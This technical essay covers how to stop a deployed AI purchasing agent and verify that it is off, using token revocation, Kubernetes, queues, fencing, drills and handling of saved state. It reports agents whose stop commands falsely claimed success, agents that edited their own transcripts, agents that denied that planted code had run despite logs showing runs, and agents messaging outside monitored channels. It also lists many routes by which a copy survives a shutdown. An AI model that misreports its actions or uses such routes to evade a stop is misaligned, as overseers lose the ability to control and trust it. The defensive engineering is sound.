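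The program, an order router called SMARS, ran on eight servers. It divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. In late July, a technician installing new code missed one of the servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and had not retested the function. The new code reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on.

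When marked orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth sent orders to the market continuously, however many shares it had already bought or sold. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold short another $3.15 billion. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading.

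One attempted fix made the problem worse. Knight's technology staff searched for the fault while the router was still connected to the market, and they returned the seven servers that had the new code to the previous version, a common way to repair software. That version contained Power Peg, so marked orders now triggered it on those seven servers as well.

Knight had earlier chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. That limit wasn't connected to the router, so exceeding it didn't block any orders. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group.

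The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The router carried at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, and disconnecting it would have made customers' orders fail. Knight would also still have held the shares it had already bought. But staff could have disconnected the router without knowing which server was at fault or why. The purchasing agent's operator should likewise block the route to the payment company first and look for the faulty worker afterwards.

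### Credentials and the tokens they leave behind

Access tokens often keep working for a while after the credential behind them is revoked, because one program issues the tokens and another service accepts them. A service that can verify a token by itself doesn't have to contact the issuer on every request, but it also receives no notice of the revocation.

Older systems issued tokens that lasted a year or even indefinitely, according to *Short-lived tokens with Long-lived authorizations*, a guide to the access standard OAuth. OAuth 2.0 lets an issuer pair a short-lived access token with a long-lived authorisation that the program uses to get the next token. Revoking the authorisation blocks renewal, so the program keeps access at most until its current token expires. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, added a standard way for a program to notify the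 issuer that a token should end. A service that doesn't check with the issuer will still accept that token.

The purchasing agent's 60 minutes is realistic. Access tokens from Microsoft's identity service last one hour by default, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*. Wong (2025), a product manager at Microsoft, says people could keep using the company's Azure DevOps service for up to an hour after an administrator disabled their accounts.

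Microsoft's remedy is for the issuer and the services to notify each other of security events directly. A service can then refuse a token almost immediately, even if its signature is valid and it has not expired, as Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains. Coverage is narrower for programs that log in under their own identity than for people. For these programs, the feature works only on requests to the Microsoft Graph service, and it excludes identities that Microsoft manages on a customer's behalf, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. A company may therefore be able to cut off an employee at once but have to wait for the tokens of an agent doing the same work to expire.

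On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, temporary credentials can last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, according to *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. Nobody can revoke one once AWS has issued it, according to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, but AWS checks its permissions on every request. An operator can therefore deny the credential all permissions while it remains valid. The change may take a few minutes to take effect, which is too slow for a 60-second stop unless a network block prevents access in the meantime.

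AWS also has a "Revoke active sessions" button, which is easy to misuse when stopping an agent. It applies to a role, a set of permissions that a program takes on when it logs in. The button denies access to every session that began before the click or within about 30 seconds after it. It doesn't affect anyone who takes on the role later, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. This suits a stolen session, because the rightful user can log in again and the thief can't. But a faulty agent still has permission to take on the role, and its scaffold may log in again automatically a minute later. The operator also has to remove that permission.

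Deleting a permission from the agent's role may not end the agent's access, because the storage or database it uses can have its own rule granting access, and only an explicit denial overrides that rule. Revocation also affects every other system that uses the role. If the payroll system shares a role with the purchasing agent, payroll stops too, so each agent should have its own role.

### A copy that nobody listed

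Suppose an engineer set up a complete copy of the purchasing agent on a test machine, with one worker, one replica and its own stock check, and then forgot about it. The machine is outside the three regions, so blocking their routes doesn't affect it. The copy makes a payment every three minutes, the same rate as one of the six regular workers, and spends $18,000 an hour.

If the operator blocks the routes but doesn't revoke the credential, the copy renews its token every hour and could pay out $432,000 a day until someone notices. If the operator also revokes the credential, the copy can pay only until its current token expires, which limits it to at most 60 minutes and $18,000. If the stop comes at a random point in the token's life, the average is 30 minutes and $9,000.

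Revoking the credential is still necessary after the routes are blocked, because in this example it is the only step that affects the forgotten copy. With five-minute tokens, the copy could pay out about $1,500 at its usual rate instead of $18,000. But the agent would have to renew its tokens twelve times as often, and an outage of more than five minutes at the issuer would halt a healthy agent.

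### Blocking at a tool gateway

A tool gateway is a program that outgoing tool calls have to pass through. The manufacturer runs its own gateway, so it can refuse the purchasing agent's calls without waiting for a token to expire or for another company to respond.

MuleSoft, a software company, sells a gateway with a kill switch for agents. The operator can stop one request, one session, one running agent or everything belonging to a customer. According to MuleSoft, the switch blocks a quarantined agent at all gateways at once, so an automatic retry can't get through by another path, and other agents refuse requests from that agent. MuleSoft's announcement gives no test results for these claims. A single command restores the agent to its state before the freeze, so the switch by itself is closer to a category 2 hold than to "off".

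A gateway can block only the traffic that passes through it. The forgotten copy on the test machine might connect to the payment company directly. The manufacturer can prevent this by asking the payment company to accept requests only from the gateway's address. Blocking traffic at the gateway would then stop the forgotten copy's requests too, whatever token it held.

If there are several gateways or controllers, each must receive the stop order. TechTarget recommends sending it as an instant message, because having each program check for orders at intervals is slower. But a program that is offline when the message goes out may never receive it, so it should also check for a standing stop order whenever it reconnects.

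### Processes that come back

Killing a process may achieve nothing if other software restarts it. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, can do this. It runs containers in groups called pods, and an operator sets how many copies of a pod there should be.

To end a pod, Kubernetes first sends a termination signal to the main process in each container. The process can then save its work and close its connections. By default it has 30 seconds before Kubernetes sends a kill signal that it can't ignore, according to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*. This resembles a category 1 stop with a timer. But if the program that manages the containers on that machine restarts during the wait, the full 30 seconds start again, so a pod may still be running after the original deadline.

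Kubernetes then replaces the pod. A component called a ReplicaSet compares the number of running pods with the declared target and creates or deletes pods until they match (Kubernetes, *ReplicaSet*). If the purchasing agent's workers ran this way with a target of six, an operator who deleted all six would soon have six new ones. To stop the workers, the operator has to set the target to zero, and Kubernetes then deletes the pods.

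Some attempts to remove a pod leave it running. To examine a fault, an engineer can detach a suspicious pod from its ReplicaSet by changing the pod's label. The detached pod keeps running and Kubernetes starts a replacement, which leaves one more pod running than before. An engineer can also delete a ReplicaSet without deleting its pods. The pods keep running without a ReplicaSet to manage them, and a new ReplicaSet with the same selection rule will take control of them.

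A process killed inside its container may also seem to have stopped for good. Kubernetes waits before restarting a container that keeps failing, starting at 10 seconds and doubling the wait each time, up to five minutes by default. An operator who checks during a long wait sees nothing running and may conclude that the kill worked.

### Queues, unfinished tasks and schedules

Killing a worker can also put its task back in the queue. Many queues keep a task until the worker confirms that it has finished. If no confirmation arrives within a set time, the queue makes the task available to other workers. Killing the purchasing agent's six workers would therefore return their 60 unfinished tasks to the queue, which would grow from 400 to 460. Any worker that started later would begin on them.

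A workflow engine, a program that guides a task through many steps, records each step as it is completed. After a crash, it uses the record to resume the task from the first unfinished step. The purchasing agent's session logs let a replacement worker resume in the same way. If a worker stops after sending a payment but before recording it, its replacement may send the payment again. The scaffold can prevent this by attaching a unique number to each payment, provided the payment company rejects any number it has already received.

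Closing a queue takes two separate controls, one that prevents anyone from adding tasks and one that prevents worker processes from taking them. The operator needs both but shouldn't delete the tasks, because some are orders that the factory needs and staff will have to place by hand. Employees who try to add a task should get an error message, or they will assume that their order is being handled.

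Suspending a schedule can also leave work running. In Kubernetes, a CronJob is a schedule, and each run it starts is a Job. Suspending the CronJob prevents later runs but doesn't affect those already under way, according to Kubernetes' *CronJob*. If the operator suspends the CronJob for the nightly invoice comparison during a run, that run keeps adding tasks. Suspending the Job itself ends its pods, with the usual signal and grace period, as Kubernetes' *Suspend Job* describes.

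A suspended schedule can also be a pending trigger. Kubernetes counts runs scheduled during a suspension as missed. If the schedule has no deadline for late starts, the missed runs begin as soon as someone lifts the suspension. Setting a short deadline in advance makes Kubernetes skip them.

### Autoscaling and failover

An autoscaler is a program that changes the number of copies to suit the load. An example in the Kubernetes documentation keeps between 3 and 10 copies, called pods, depending on how busy their processors are. If an operator reduces such a group from 10 pods to 1, the autoscaler brings it back up to at least 3.

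A partial stop can make a deployment grow. When the operator blocks the tools, sessions may keep retrying their failed calls. An autoscaler that measures activity counts these retries the same as useful work, so it may add replicas. The purchasing agent has a fixed number of replicas, but an operator whose deployment uses an autoscaler should disable it before reducing the number of replicas.

Failover causes more trouble for the purchasing agent. The failover rule has to run outside the two main regions, or it would fail with them, so shutting down everything in both regions triggers it. Blocking the network may also trigger it, because a region that can't send replies looks the same from outside as one that has lost power.

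Step 1 therefore has to cover the standby region, even though nothing is running there. If the rule starts new replicas before the operator disables it in step 3, those replicas can't reach any tool. The operator then has extra processes to end, but the agent still can't pay anyone.

### Machines that don't answer

A machine that has lost contact with its controller may still be working. In Kubernetes, the program on each machine that starts and ends pods gets its instructions from a central control program. If the connection fails, the pods keep running, and nobody can change them through Kubernetes until it returns. AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections* treats this as a form of stability, which it is for an online shop that needs to stay open, but it also means that an order to stop an agent won't reach the machine while it is disconnected.

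By default, Kubernetes leaves pods assigned to an unreachable machine for five minutes before marking them for deletion. The machine can't receive the deletion order, so the pods may keep running there, according to Kubernetes' *Taints and Tolerations*. Meanwhile, the ReplicaSet may start replacements elsewhere, leaving two sets of pods doing the same work.

If an operator forces a pod's deletion, Kubernetes removes the pod from its records without waiting for the machine to confirm that the pod has stopped, so it may keep running indefinitely. Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* describes the command as the operator's assertion that the pod will never again contact the others in its group. If the operator is wrong, two pods with the same identity may write to the same data and damage it.

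Fencing is the safer method. The cluster or its operator cuts off an unreachable machine instead of assuming that it has stopped, and does so without relying on the machine to carry out a command. A separate controller can switch off the machine's power, a network switch can close its connection, or the storage system can refuse its writes. Some engineers call the first method STONITH, for "shoot the other node in the head".

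Red Hat's *Recovery for StatefulSet pods* requires the operator to power off or disconnect the old machine before forcing the deletion of its pods when work moves from a failed zone to a healthy one. HPE's *Recreate StatefulSet Pods on Another Node* limits forced deletion to pods known to have ended, because forced deletion can corrupt data.

Both procedures, though, are meant to restart the work elsewhere. Once the operator forces the deletion, the system recreates the pod on another machine. Someone who followed them during a stop would start a new copy of the agent, unless the target number of replicas was already zero.

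A gateway can also fence off workers that started before a stop. It gives each worker a number when the worker starts, and accepts calls only from workers with the current number. At a stop, the gateway moves to the next number without issuing it to any worker. A worker that was out of contact during the stop may reconnect an hour later and try to finish its order, but the gateway refuses the call.

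### The purchasing agent, second by second

The table shows a category 0 stop of the purchasing agent, carried out by a program outside the deployment. In this example, the agent runs on Kubernetes, and times are measured from when the order reaches the controls. The operator has shortened the grace period in advance from 30 seconds to 10, because sessions without access to any tool have little left to finish.

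| Seconds | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Block the routes out of all three regions, except the management route | No new tool call gets out, though payments already accepted go through |
| 5 | Revoke the credentials for all five tools | No copy, listed or not, can obtain a new payment token |
| 10 | Close the queue in both directions and disconnect incoming mail | The 400 waiting tasks stay where they are |
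| 15 | Suspend the three schedules and any run in progress, disable the failover rule and stop the supervisor | Nothing remains that would start a worker or a replica |
| 20 | Set the targets for workers and replicas to zero | All 6 workers and 24 replicas receive the termination signal |
| 30 | Kill whatever is still running | The remaining sessions end, and unfinished tasks return to the closed queue |
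| 40 | Power off every machine that hasn't confirmed | Unreachable workers and replicas lose their power |
| 60 | Time limit | The stop has succeeded, failed or left something unknown |

If every command works, payments end within a few seconds, once those in progress have gone through. The later steps also limit the damage if an earlier one fails. For example, if the block at second 0 doesn't take effect, the workers' tokens let them keep paying until second 30, but at the usual rate they would make only one more payment, worth $900.

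Suppose one machine, with a worker and its ten sessions, has lost contact with Kubernetes. It receives neither the signal at second 20 nor the kill at second 30. It still can't pay anyone, because the block is in the region's network rather than on the machine. At second 40, the stop program asks the cloud provider to cut the machine's power. If the provider hasn't confirmed by second 60, the program should report the stop as unfinished and keep trying.

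The last tokens can stay valid for up to an hour after second 5, so the routes must stay blocked for that hour, even if an engineer wants to reopen one to fetch logs.

### How each mistake shows itself

Most mistakes in the sequence leave a recognisable sign, though often in a record that the person running the stop isn't watching.

| Mistake | Sign |
|---|---|
| Killing the workers but not the supervisor | Six workers are running, all of them only seconds old |
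| Revoking sessions but not the right to log in | The issuer's log shows new logins by the agent after the revocation |
| Revoking the credential but not blocking the routes | Payments continue for up to an hour, then end without anyone doing anything |
| Leaving the queue open to workers | The queue rises from 400 tasks to 460, then starts to shrink |
| Suspending a schedule but not its current run | New tasks appear after the suspension |
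| Leaving the failover rule active | Both main regions show no replicas, and the standby region starts some a few minutes later |
| Forcing the deletion of a pod on an unreachable machine | Kubernetes lists no such pod, but the network log shows traffic from its machine |
| Revoking a role that other systems share | Staff elsewhere report that unrelated programs have lost access |
| Missing a copy | Payments continue at a fraction of the usual rate, from an unfamiliar address |

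When payments end by themselves after an hour, staff may credit whatever they tried last, such as restarting a server at minute 55, and use the same fix next time. Comparing the time of the last payment with the expiry time of the last token would show the real cause.

Some signs of an incomplete stop take much longer to appear. If the operator forgets to disable the monthly renewal of standing orders, the agent may look inactive for weeks. If someone has reopened the queue and the routes for another purpose by the time the renewal runs, it will add its tasks and any running worker will carry them out.

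## Checking that the system is off

When the stop program reports at second 60, it relies mostly on replies from the software it has just ordered to stop, and those replies can be wrong. In the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open after the control system had ordered it to close, and the reactor lost cooling water. The control room had no indicator of the valve's position. The engineering institution IChemE lists this among the root causes and notes that a signal showing the command to close is not an adequate substitute. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later required plants to show the position of such valves in the control room.

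Feldgoise and colleagues include verification among the questions that anyone ordering an AI shutdown may have to answer, but don't describe a method. The checks and the drill below are a proposal, based partly on how electricians confirm that a circuit is dead.

### Evidence from outside the deployment

The US rule for electrical work, *Selection and use of work practices* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022), requires a qualified person to check a circuit before anyone treats it as dead. That person tries the operating controls, or otherwise verifies that the equipment can't restart, and then measures the exposed parts with a tester. The measurement must also cover current arriving by an unexpected route. Above 600 volts, the person must also check the tester immediately before and after the test, because a broken tester can read zero on a live wire.

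An AI operator can check that an agent is off by trying to start it, measuring its effects from outside, and confirming that the measuring instruments work.

An agent's own software is a poor way to check that the agent is off. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested how three coding agents stop a background task, with five runs for each agent. In all five Claude Code runs, the stop command reported success and removed the task from the agent's list while the process kept running. OpenAI's Codex CLI stopped its task correctly, and Google's Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one. With permission checks switched off, Claude Code and Codex CLI could also rewrite their own session transcripts, and a log that an agent can edit is weak evidence about that agent.

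Written reports from agents have similar gaps. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents triggered planted code in 62 trials but mentioned the security problem in only 13 of their final reports. In three of those 13, the agent denied that the code had run, although independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 runs. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) found a gap of 40.7 percentage points between what a supervisor could learn about a task from an agent's routine reports and what the full record of the work contained.

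In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) proposes an independent verifier for tests of AI systems. The verifier checks whether a network control blocked a particular test connection by examining a network trace that someone else collected. Neither the agents nor the control under test can alter the trace or the criteria for judging it.

The purchasing agent's operator has several sources of this kind:

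- **Access logs at the tools.** The payment company's log shows which payments arrived, when, and with which token.
- **Network flow records.** These show traffic leaving a region, even to a service missing from the inventory, but usually not what the traffic contained.
- **Billing.** The cloud provider charges for machines that the operator has forgotten, though the charge may appear hours or days later.
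- **Processor load and power draw.** A high reading shows that a machine is working, but a low one doesn't show that it is off. A replica waiting for its next request does little computing while the weights stay loaded in memory.

### A check for each condition

The table gives one check for each of the five conditions after a category 0 stop of the purchasing agent. The 60-minute watch starts at second 60 and ends after the access tokens have expired.

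| Condition | What to observe | Independent source | For how long | What refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No outside action | Payments, orders, emails and database changes | Logs at the receiving end, and network flow records | 60 minutes | An action accepted after second 60 |
| 2. No execution | Machines and processes | The cloud provider's machine list, processor load, and process records the agent can't edit | 60 minutes | Any process of the deployment, even an idle one |
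| 3. No pending trigger | Schedules, queues, restart and failover rules, and the mailbox | Their settings, read directly | At the start and end of the watch | An enabled trigger, or a test task that starts |
| 4. Every known replica | Each copy in the inventory, and signs of others | The provider's list for every region, the bill, and the credential issuer's log | 60 minutes, then again when the bill arrives | A copy still running, or a login attempt by the agent |
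| 5. Deliberate restart | What happens after an ordinary event, such as a new task | The sources for conditions 1 and 2 | 10 minutes after each event | Any process that starts |

An empty payment log could mean that the block works or that the log has failed. To test the log, the finance department can pay a supplier one dollar under its own login and confirm that the payment appears there. The operator should also send a harmless request along each blocked route and confirm that it doesn't arrive.

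Timestamps can also be misleading. If the payment company's clock is two seconds behind the operator's, a payment accepted at second 61 appears in the log at second 59. Joshi met the same problem on a smaller scale, in a test that counted events as coming after the stop when they arrived in the same millisecond. The operator should compare the clocks in advance and treat any action logged within that difference of the stop time as unresolved.

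For condition 2, a continuous record of process starts is safer than checking the process list, even repeatedly. In one experiment, Li and colleagues sampled the list repeatedly and still missed one of fifteen short-lived processes. *AuthorityLens* (2026), which includes a set of test tasks for agents, counts a worker as stopped only if the operating system lists it as stopped and its heartbeat, a signal it sends at regular intervals, doesn't advance while someone watches. The search also has to include commands that a dead program started. Joshi found that killing a run at one particular moment during startup left its command running.

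Queues need careful checking under condition 3, because a program that requests the next message from a queue may get an empty reply even though messages remain. AWS's *Confirming that an Amazon SQS queue is empty* tells operators to stop everything that adds messages and then watch three counts: messages waiting, messages delayed until later, and messages that a worker has taken but not finished. The queue is empty when all three stay at zero for several minutes. The purchasing agent's queue holds up to 460 tasks, so it won't be empty after a category 0 stop. Its operator should instead check that the total stays constant and that the count of tasks taken but not finished falls to zero and stays there.

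Some triggers, such as a program Lu gives as an example, start a task when they stop receiving a regular signal from the agent. Stopping the agent would start that task, so the operator has to find and disable the program first. The purchasing agent's failover rule works this way.

The credential issuer's log is the best place to look for copies that nobody listed. If the forgotten copy on the test machine is still running, it will try to renew its token within the hour. The issuer will refuse, but its log will show the attempt and the address it came from.

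To check condition 5, an employee can add the task "buy 20 boxes of gloves", a colleague can send an email written like a supplier's, and an engineer can restart one of the machines. None of these should start the agent. The network routes stay blocked throughout, so a worker that does start can't buy anything.

The five conditions have to hold at the same time, and checks made one after another can miss a change that happens between checks. Suppose the operator finds the standby region empty at 2:00 and the two main regions empty at 2:10. Both observations may be correct even though the failover rule started replicas in the standby region at 2:05. All the watches should therefore cover the same hour. The agent may meet the conditions within 60 seconds, but gathering good evidence of that takes much longer.

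### Idle workers and messages in transit

Before ending a category 1 wind-down early, the operator has to know that all the work is done. Checking that every program is idle is not enough, as the following case shows.

A worker asks one sub-agent, Quotes, to compare prices, and goes idle while it waits. Quotes finishes its part, asks a second sub-agent, Delivery, to look up delivery dates, and also goes idle. The request takes two seconds to arrive. Anyone who checks all three programs during that time will find them idle, but the request will then wake Delivery.

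Computer scientists call this problem termination detection. A computation spread over several programs has terminated only when every program is idle and no message is in transit. Checking the programs again doesn't solve the problem, because another message may be in transit during the second check.

Dijkstra and Scholten's *Termination detection for diffusing computations* (1980) solves this problem by adding a return signal for every message. Each program keeps two numbers. *C* is the number of signals it has yet to send for messages it has received, and *D* is the number of signals it has yet to receive for messages it has sent. A program may send all but the last of its outstanding signals at any time. It may send the last one only when *D* is zero, and it then can't send any messages until a new one arrives, so it should finish its own work first. The last signal always goes to the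 sender of the message that originally activated the program.

Each cell in the table lists *C*, then *D*. I kept the example short by having the sub-agents write their results to a shared file, so the only messages are requests.

| Event | Worker | Quotes | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The queue gives the worker a task | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The worker's request reaches Quotes | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
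| Quotes sends its request to Delivery and goes idle | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| The request arrives and wakes Delivery | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Delivery finishes and signals Quotes | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Quotes signals the worker | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The worker places the order and signals the queue | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the third row, all three programs are idle while a request is in transit. Quotes has already counted that request in its *D*, so it can't signal the worker. The worker then can't signal the queue, so nobody receives a false report that the task is complete.

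The proof that this always works arranges the programs in a tree. Each active or waiting program hangs from the program that woke it, and the root is the outside source of the task. A program leaves the tree when it returns its last signal. It can do this only when it is waiting for no signals itself, which means no other program hangs from it. When the program that received the original task sends its last signal, the tree is empty and no program is left that could send a message. Dijkstra and Scholten also prove that once the work has ended, this final signal will eventually arrive.

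The method assumes that the work starts at a single point, that each program sends a finite number of messages, and that every program follows the signalling rules. The purchasing agent starts work at several points, but the scaffold could run the method separately for each task or use a later method designed for several starting points. If a sub-agent crashes, it never returns its signal, so the method never reports that the task has finished. This error is safe because the wind-down timer will end the wait anyway.

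A program that communicates outside the counted channels is more dangerous, because the method may then report that the work has finished when it hasn't. The count would have missed the OpenAI agents that set up their own message board in July 2026. The scaffold should keep the counts without relying on the model's output, and Lu would store the records of delegated work where agents can't modify them.

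The method also misses schedules that haven't fired yet, because they haven't sent a message. It doesn't help after a category 0 stop either, because killed programs don't return signals.

### What a quiet period can show

Silence is good evidence that something frequent has stopped. Suppose an agent acts at random times, with an average gap of *g* minutes between actions. If it is still running, the chance of seeing no action for *t* minutes is

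*e*^(−*t*/*g*),

which falls to 1% when *t* is about 4.6 times *g*. The purchasing agent pays every half minute on average, so a quiet period of 2.3 minutes would be surprising if it were still paying. For the forgotten copy, which pays every three minutes, the same level of confidence takes about 14 minutes.

Watching the agent is a nearly useless way to check that the monthly renewal of standing orders is off. Suppose the operator stops the agent on the 3rd of the month and watches it until the 10th. The next renewal is due on the 1st of the following month, so nothing will happen that week whether or not someone suspended the schedule. An operator who thought there was a 50% chance that the schedule was still active should think the same after the quiet week. Someone has to open the schedule and check whether it is enabled and when it will next run.

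The same problem arises over shorter periods. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a loop that repeats a task at a fixed interval. Esc and Ctrl+C stop some other loops but not this one, which runs for seven days unless the user has it cancelled. If the interval is 12 hours, a user who presses Esc and sees no activity all afternoon could easily conclude that the loop has ended.

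A scheduled task that doesn't run on its due date hasn't necessarily been turned off. In the experiments behind *Agents of Chaos* (2026), scheduled tasks often failed to run because of software faults. A renewal that doesn't run on the 1st may still be enabled and may run the next month.

### Twenty-four reports and one silent replica

Suppose each of the 24 replicas reports that it has stopped, and each report has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 24 reports are right is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, which leaves about a 21% chance that at least one replica is still running. To reduce that to 1%, each report would have to be wrong only about once in 2,400 times.

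Adding a second source is easier than making a single report that reliable. If the cloud provider's machine list is also wrong 1% of the time, and its errors are independent of those in the first reports, both will be wrong about a given replica once in 10,000 times. The chance of missing at least one of the 24 replicas then falls to about 0.24%.

The errors may not be independent, however. If all 24 reports come from the same Kubernetes record, they may all be right or all be wrong. In that case the chance of any error is only about 1%, but an error could affect all 24 replicas. Checking the same record again would add no evidence.

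Suppose 23 replicas have confirmed that they stopped, but one doesn't respond and its heartbeat has ended. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for how agents report their condition, notes that a heartbeat can end because an agent has stopped, crashed or lost its connection. *HPC-vQPU* (2026), a design for running quantum computing jobs on shared supercomputers, handles this case well. When a heartbeat expires, the system makes the job eligible for recovery but doesn't treat the expiry as proof that the job failed.

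The operator may not declare the purchasing agent off until someone has isolated the silent replica by fencing. If the cloud provider confirms that it has cut the machine's power, the replica meets condition 2. If the fencing only closed its network connection, the replica can't affect anything outside but may still be running, so the agent as a whole isn't off.

### A drill on the live deployment

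A drill shows whether the stop and the checks work on the real deployment, including parts that a test copy may lack. The observer who runs the drill shouldn't be someone who normally carries out the stop. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, has a similar rule for inspections of lockout procedures.

An ordinary category 0 stop would leave about $6,000 worth of sessions half-finished. To avoid this, the operator can hold the real queue, let the real sessions finish, and then fill all 60 sessions with test tasks. The workers and replicas are still busy when the stop happens, but the stop interrupts only test work.

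Each test task has its own number and places a one-dollar order with a dummy supplier that the manufacturer controls. The observer plants them wherever work can begin:

- two in the queue, one of them delayed by five minutes;
- one in each of the three schedulers, due ten minutes after the stop, so that the monthly scheduler doesn't have to wait until the 1st;
- one in an email that will reach the agent's mailbox after the stop;
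- one that an employee will submit by hand after the stop.

Before the stop, the observer runs one example of each kind of test task and confirms that the order reaches the dummy supplier. Otherwise, a task that never worked would look as if the stop had blocked it. Li and colleagues made this mistake at first when checking whether downloaded content stayed behind after a task. Two agents passed because their download tool had refused the request, so nothing was downloaded.

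The observer also leaves five harmless survivors for the staff to find, such as a copy of a worker on an unlisted machine and a process that has lost contact with its supervisor. The command that starts each one includes its test number, so nobody mistakes it for a real fault.

The observer then gives the stop order without warning and starts the clock. The dummy supplier's log shows when the last order arrived, which measures the stop better than when the stop program reported success. The staff search for anything that survived the stop, using the inventory and the outside sources but without seeing the observer's list.

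The staff can also use the planted survivors to estimate roughly how many real ones the search has missed. If they find four of the five planted survivors, their success rate is about 80%. If they also find four real survivors, there were probably about five, so about one is still running. Real survivors may be harder to find than planted ones, in which case more are still running.

The drill has three possible results, in line with Zhu and Wang's three verdicts:

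| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Pass | No order reached the dummy supplier after second 60, no test task started during the hour, the staff found every planted survivor and no real one, and every source worked before and after the stop |
| Fail | Any of those observations came out the other way |
| Inconclusive | Nothing failed, but the evidence for at least one criterion is missing |

A survivor counts as a failure even if the staff catch it quickly, because the stop should have ended it. Planted survivors are exempt because the observer put them beyond the stop's reach. The staff should repeat an inconclusive drill once they have repaired the missing source.

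Passing a stop drill once is limited evidence that the stop is reliable. Joshi had a stop test that failed once in ten runs, and he never found the cause. A stop that fails one time in ten will pass a single drill 90% of the time and five drills in a row 59% of the time. Li and colleagues calculate that five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. How many times to repeat the drill depends on how reliable the stop must be.

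The observer writes the record during the drill. OSHA requires a lockout inspection certificate to identify the machine, the date, the employees involved and the inspector. The record of an AI drill also needs the version of the inventory, the settings of each control, the times of the order and the last action, and the source and result of each check. Lu would have the verifier recheck a control whenever a change to the environment could affect it, and recorded settings make such a change easy to see. Finally, the observer deletes the test tasks one by one, because a forgotten task is a pending trigger.

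### Stating what is off

When OpenAI staff reported in July 2026 that every workload using one family of models was shut down, they had missed one. "Every workload" was a claim about the world, while the evidence could only cover the workloads that staff knew about. A good statement gives the time, the list behind the claim, the evidence and the exceptions. For example, the purchasing agent's operator could write:

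> At 3:01 p.m. on 5 December, the purchasing agent was off except for one model replica in the second region. We have closed that replica's network connection but don't know whether it is still running. The other 23 replicas, all 6 workers, and every schedule and queue in version 12 of the inventory passed the five checks between 2:01 and 3:01 p.m. Two orders placed before the stop will still arrive. We have not searched employees' laptops. We will report again at 4 p.m.

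An agent that is "off except for" some part is not off. The phrase identifies the part that has not met the conditions, and the next sentence has to explain what that part can still do. The finance manager can then see that the replica cannot make a payment. A status page with room for only one label should show "not off" until the cloud provider confirms that it has cut the power.

Some exceptions are too large to describe this way. "Off except for the payment tool" would mislead most readers, because payments are the main thing they want stopped. If the part left running can still act outside the deployment, the statement should begin with that, as in "The agent can still make payments".

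A statement also covers only the period the operator watched. OSHA requires workers to keep verifying that a machine is isolated for as long as dangerous energy could build up again. In an AI deployment, an engineer might install an update that enables a schedule, or issue a new credential for another purpose. While staff repair the accounts database, the operator should keep watching the issuer's log and the network records, and should withdraw the statement if agent activity appears in either.

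## Saved state, lockout and restart

After the purchasing agent has passed every check, its session logs, memory files and model weights are still intact on disk, and someone with the right permissions could use them to restart it. The operator has to decide what to keep, who may use it, and what must happen before the agent runs again. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that none fully specifies what to preserve after a stop or when operation may resume.

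### What saved state makes possible

Saved state is easier to manage when the operator sorts it by what someone could do with it: resume the same task, rebuild the agent, reconstruct events, or only save computing time.

| Saved state | What it contains | Main use | After a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The prompts, outputs and tool results of a session | Resuming a task and reconstructing events | Copy for investigators, then seal |
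| Workflow checkpoint | The last completed step and the data for the next one | Resuming a task | Seal until staff have reviewed the task |
| Memory files | Notes for later sessions | Rebuilding the agent | Seal, and inspect before reuse |
| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for one job | Rebuilding the agent | Seal |
| Weights | The numbers that determine the model's output | Rebuilding the agent | Seal |
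| Logs | Times, logins and tool calls | Reconstructing events | Copy to storage that the agent can't change |
| Model cache | Stored computation for text already processed | Saving computing time | Discard |

Conversation history is the hardest to handle, because investigators need it and a replacement worker could resume from it, even one running a different model. The operator can give investigators a read-only copy and move the original to where workers can't access it.

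Automatic deletion can also destroy evidence. GitHub (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5, one of the two models it withdrew in June 2026, for up to 30 days before deleting them. Conversations from the model's first day, 9 June, would therefore have been deleted by 9 July. An operator should suspend automatic deletion as part of the stop, unless a law or contract forbids it.

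### Instructions left for other agents

An agent may also leave instructions in places that nobody thinks of as its saved state. Suppose the purchasing agent wrongly matched an invoice to a delivery and wrote in a shared file, "This supplier is pre-approved, pay without checking." A replacement agent with a new model and a new credential could read the file and pay the next false invoice. Or suppose the purchasing agent opened a ticket asking the maintenance department to order 500 bearings every Monday. If that department has its own agent working through the tickets, it could keep placing the orders after the purchasing agent is stopped.

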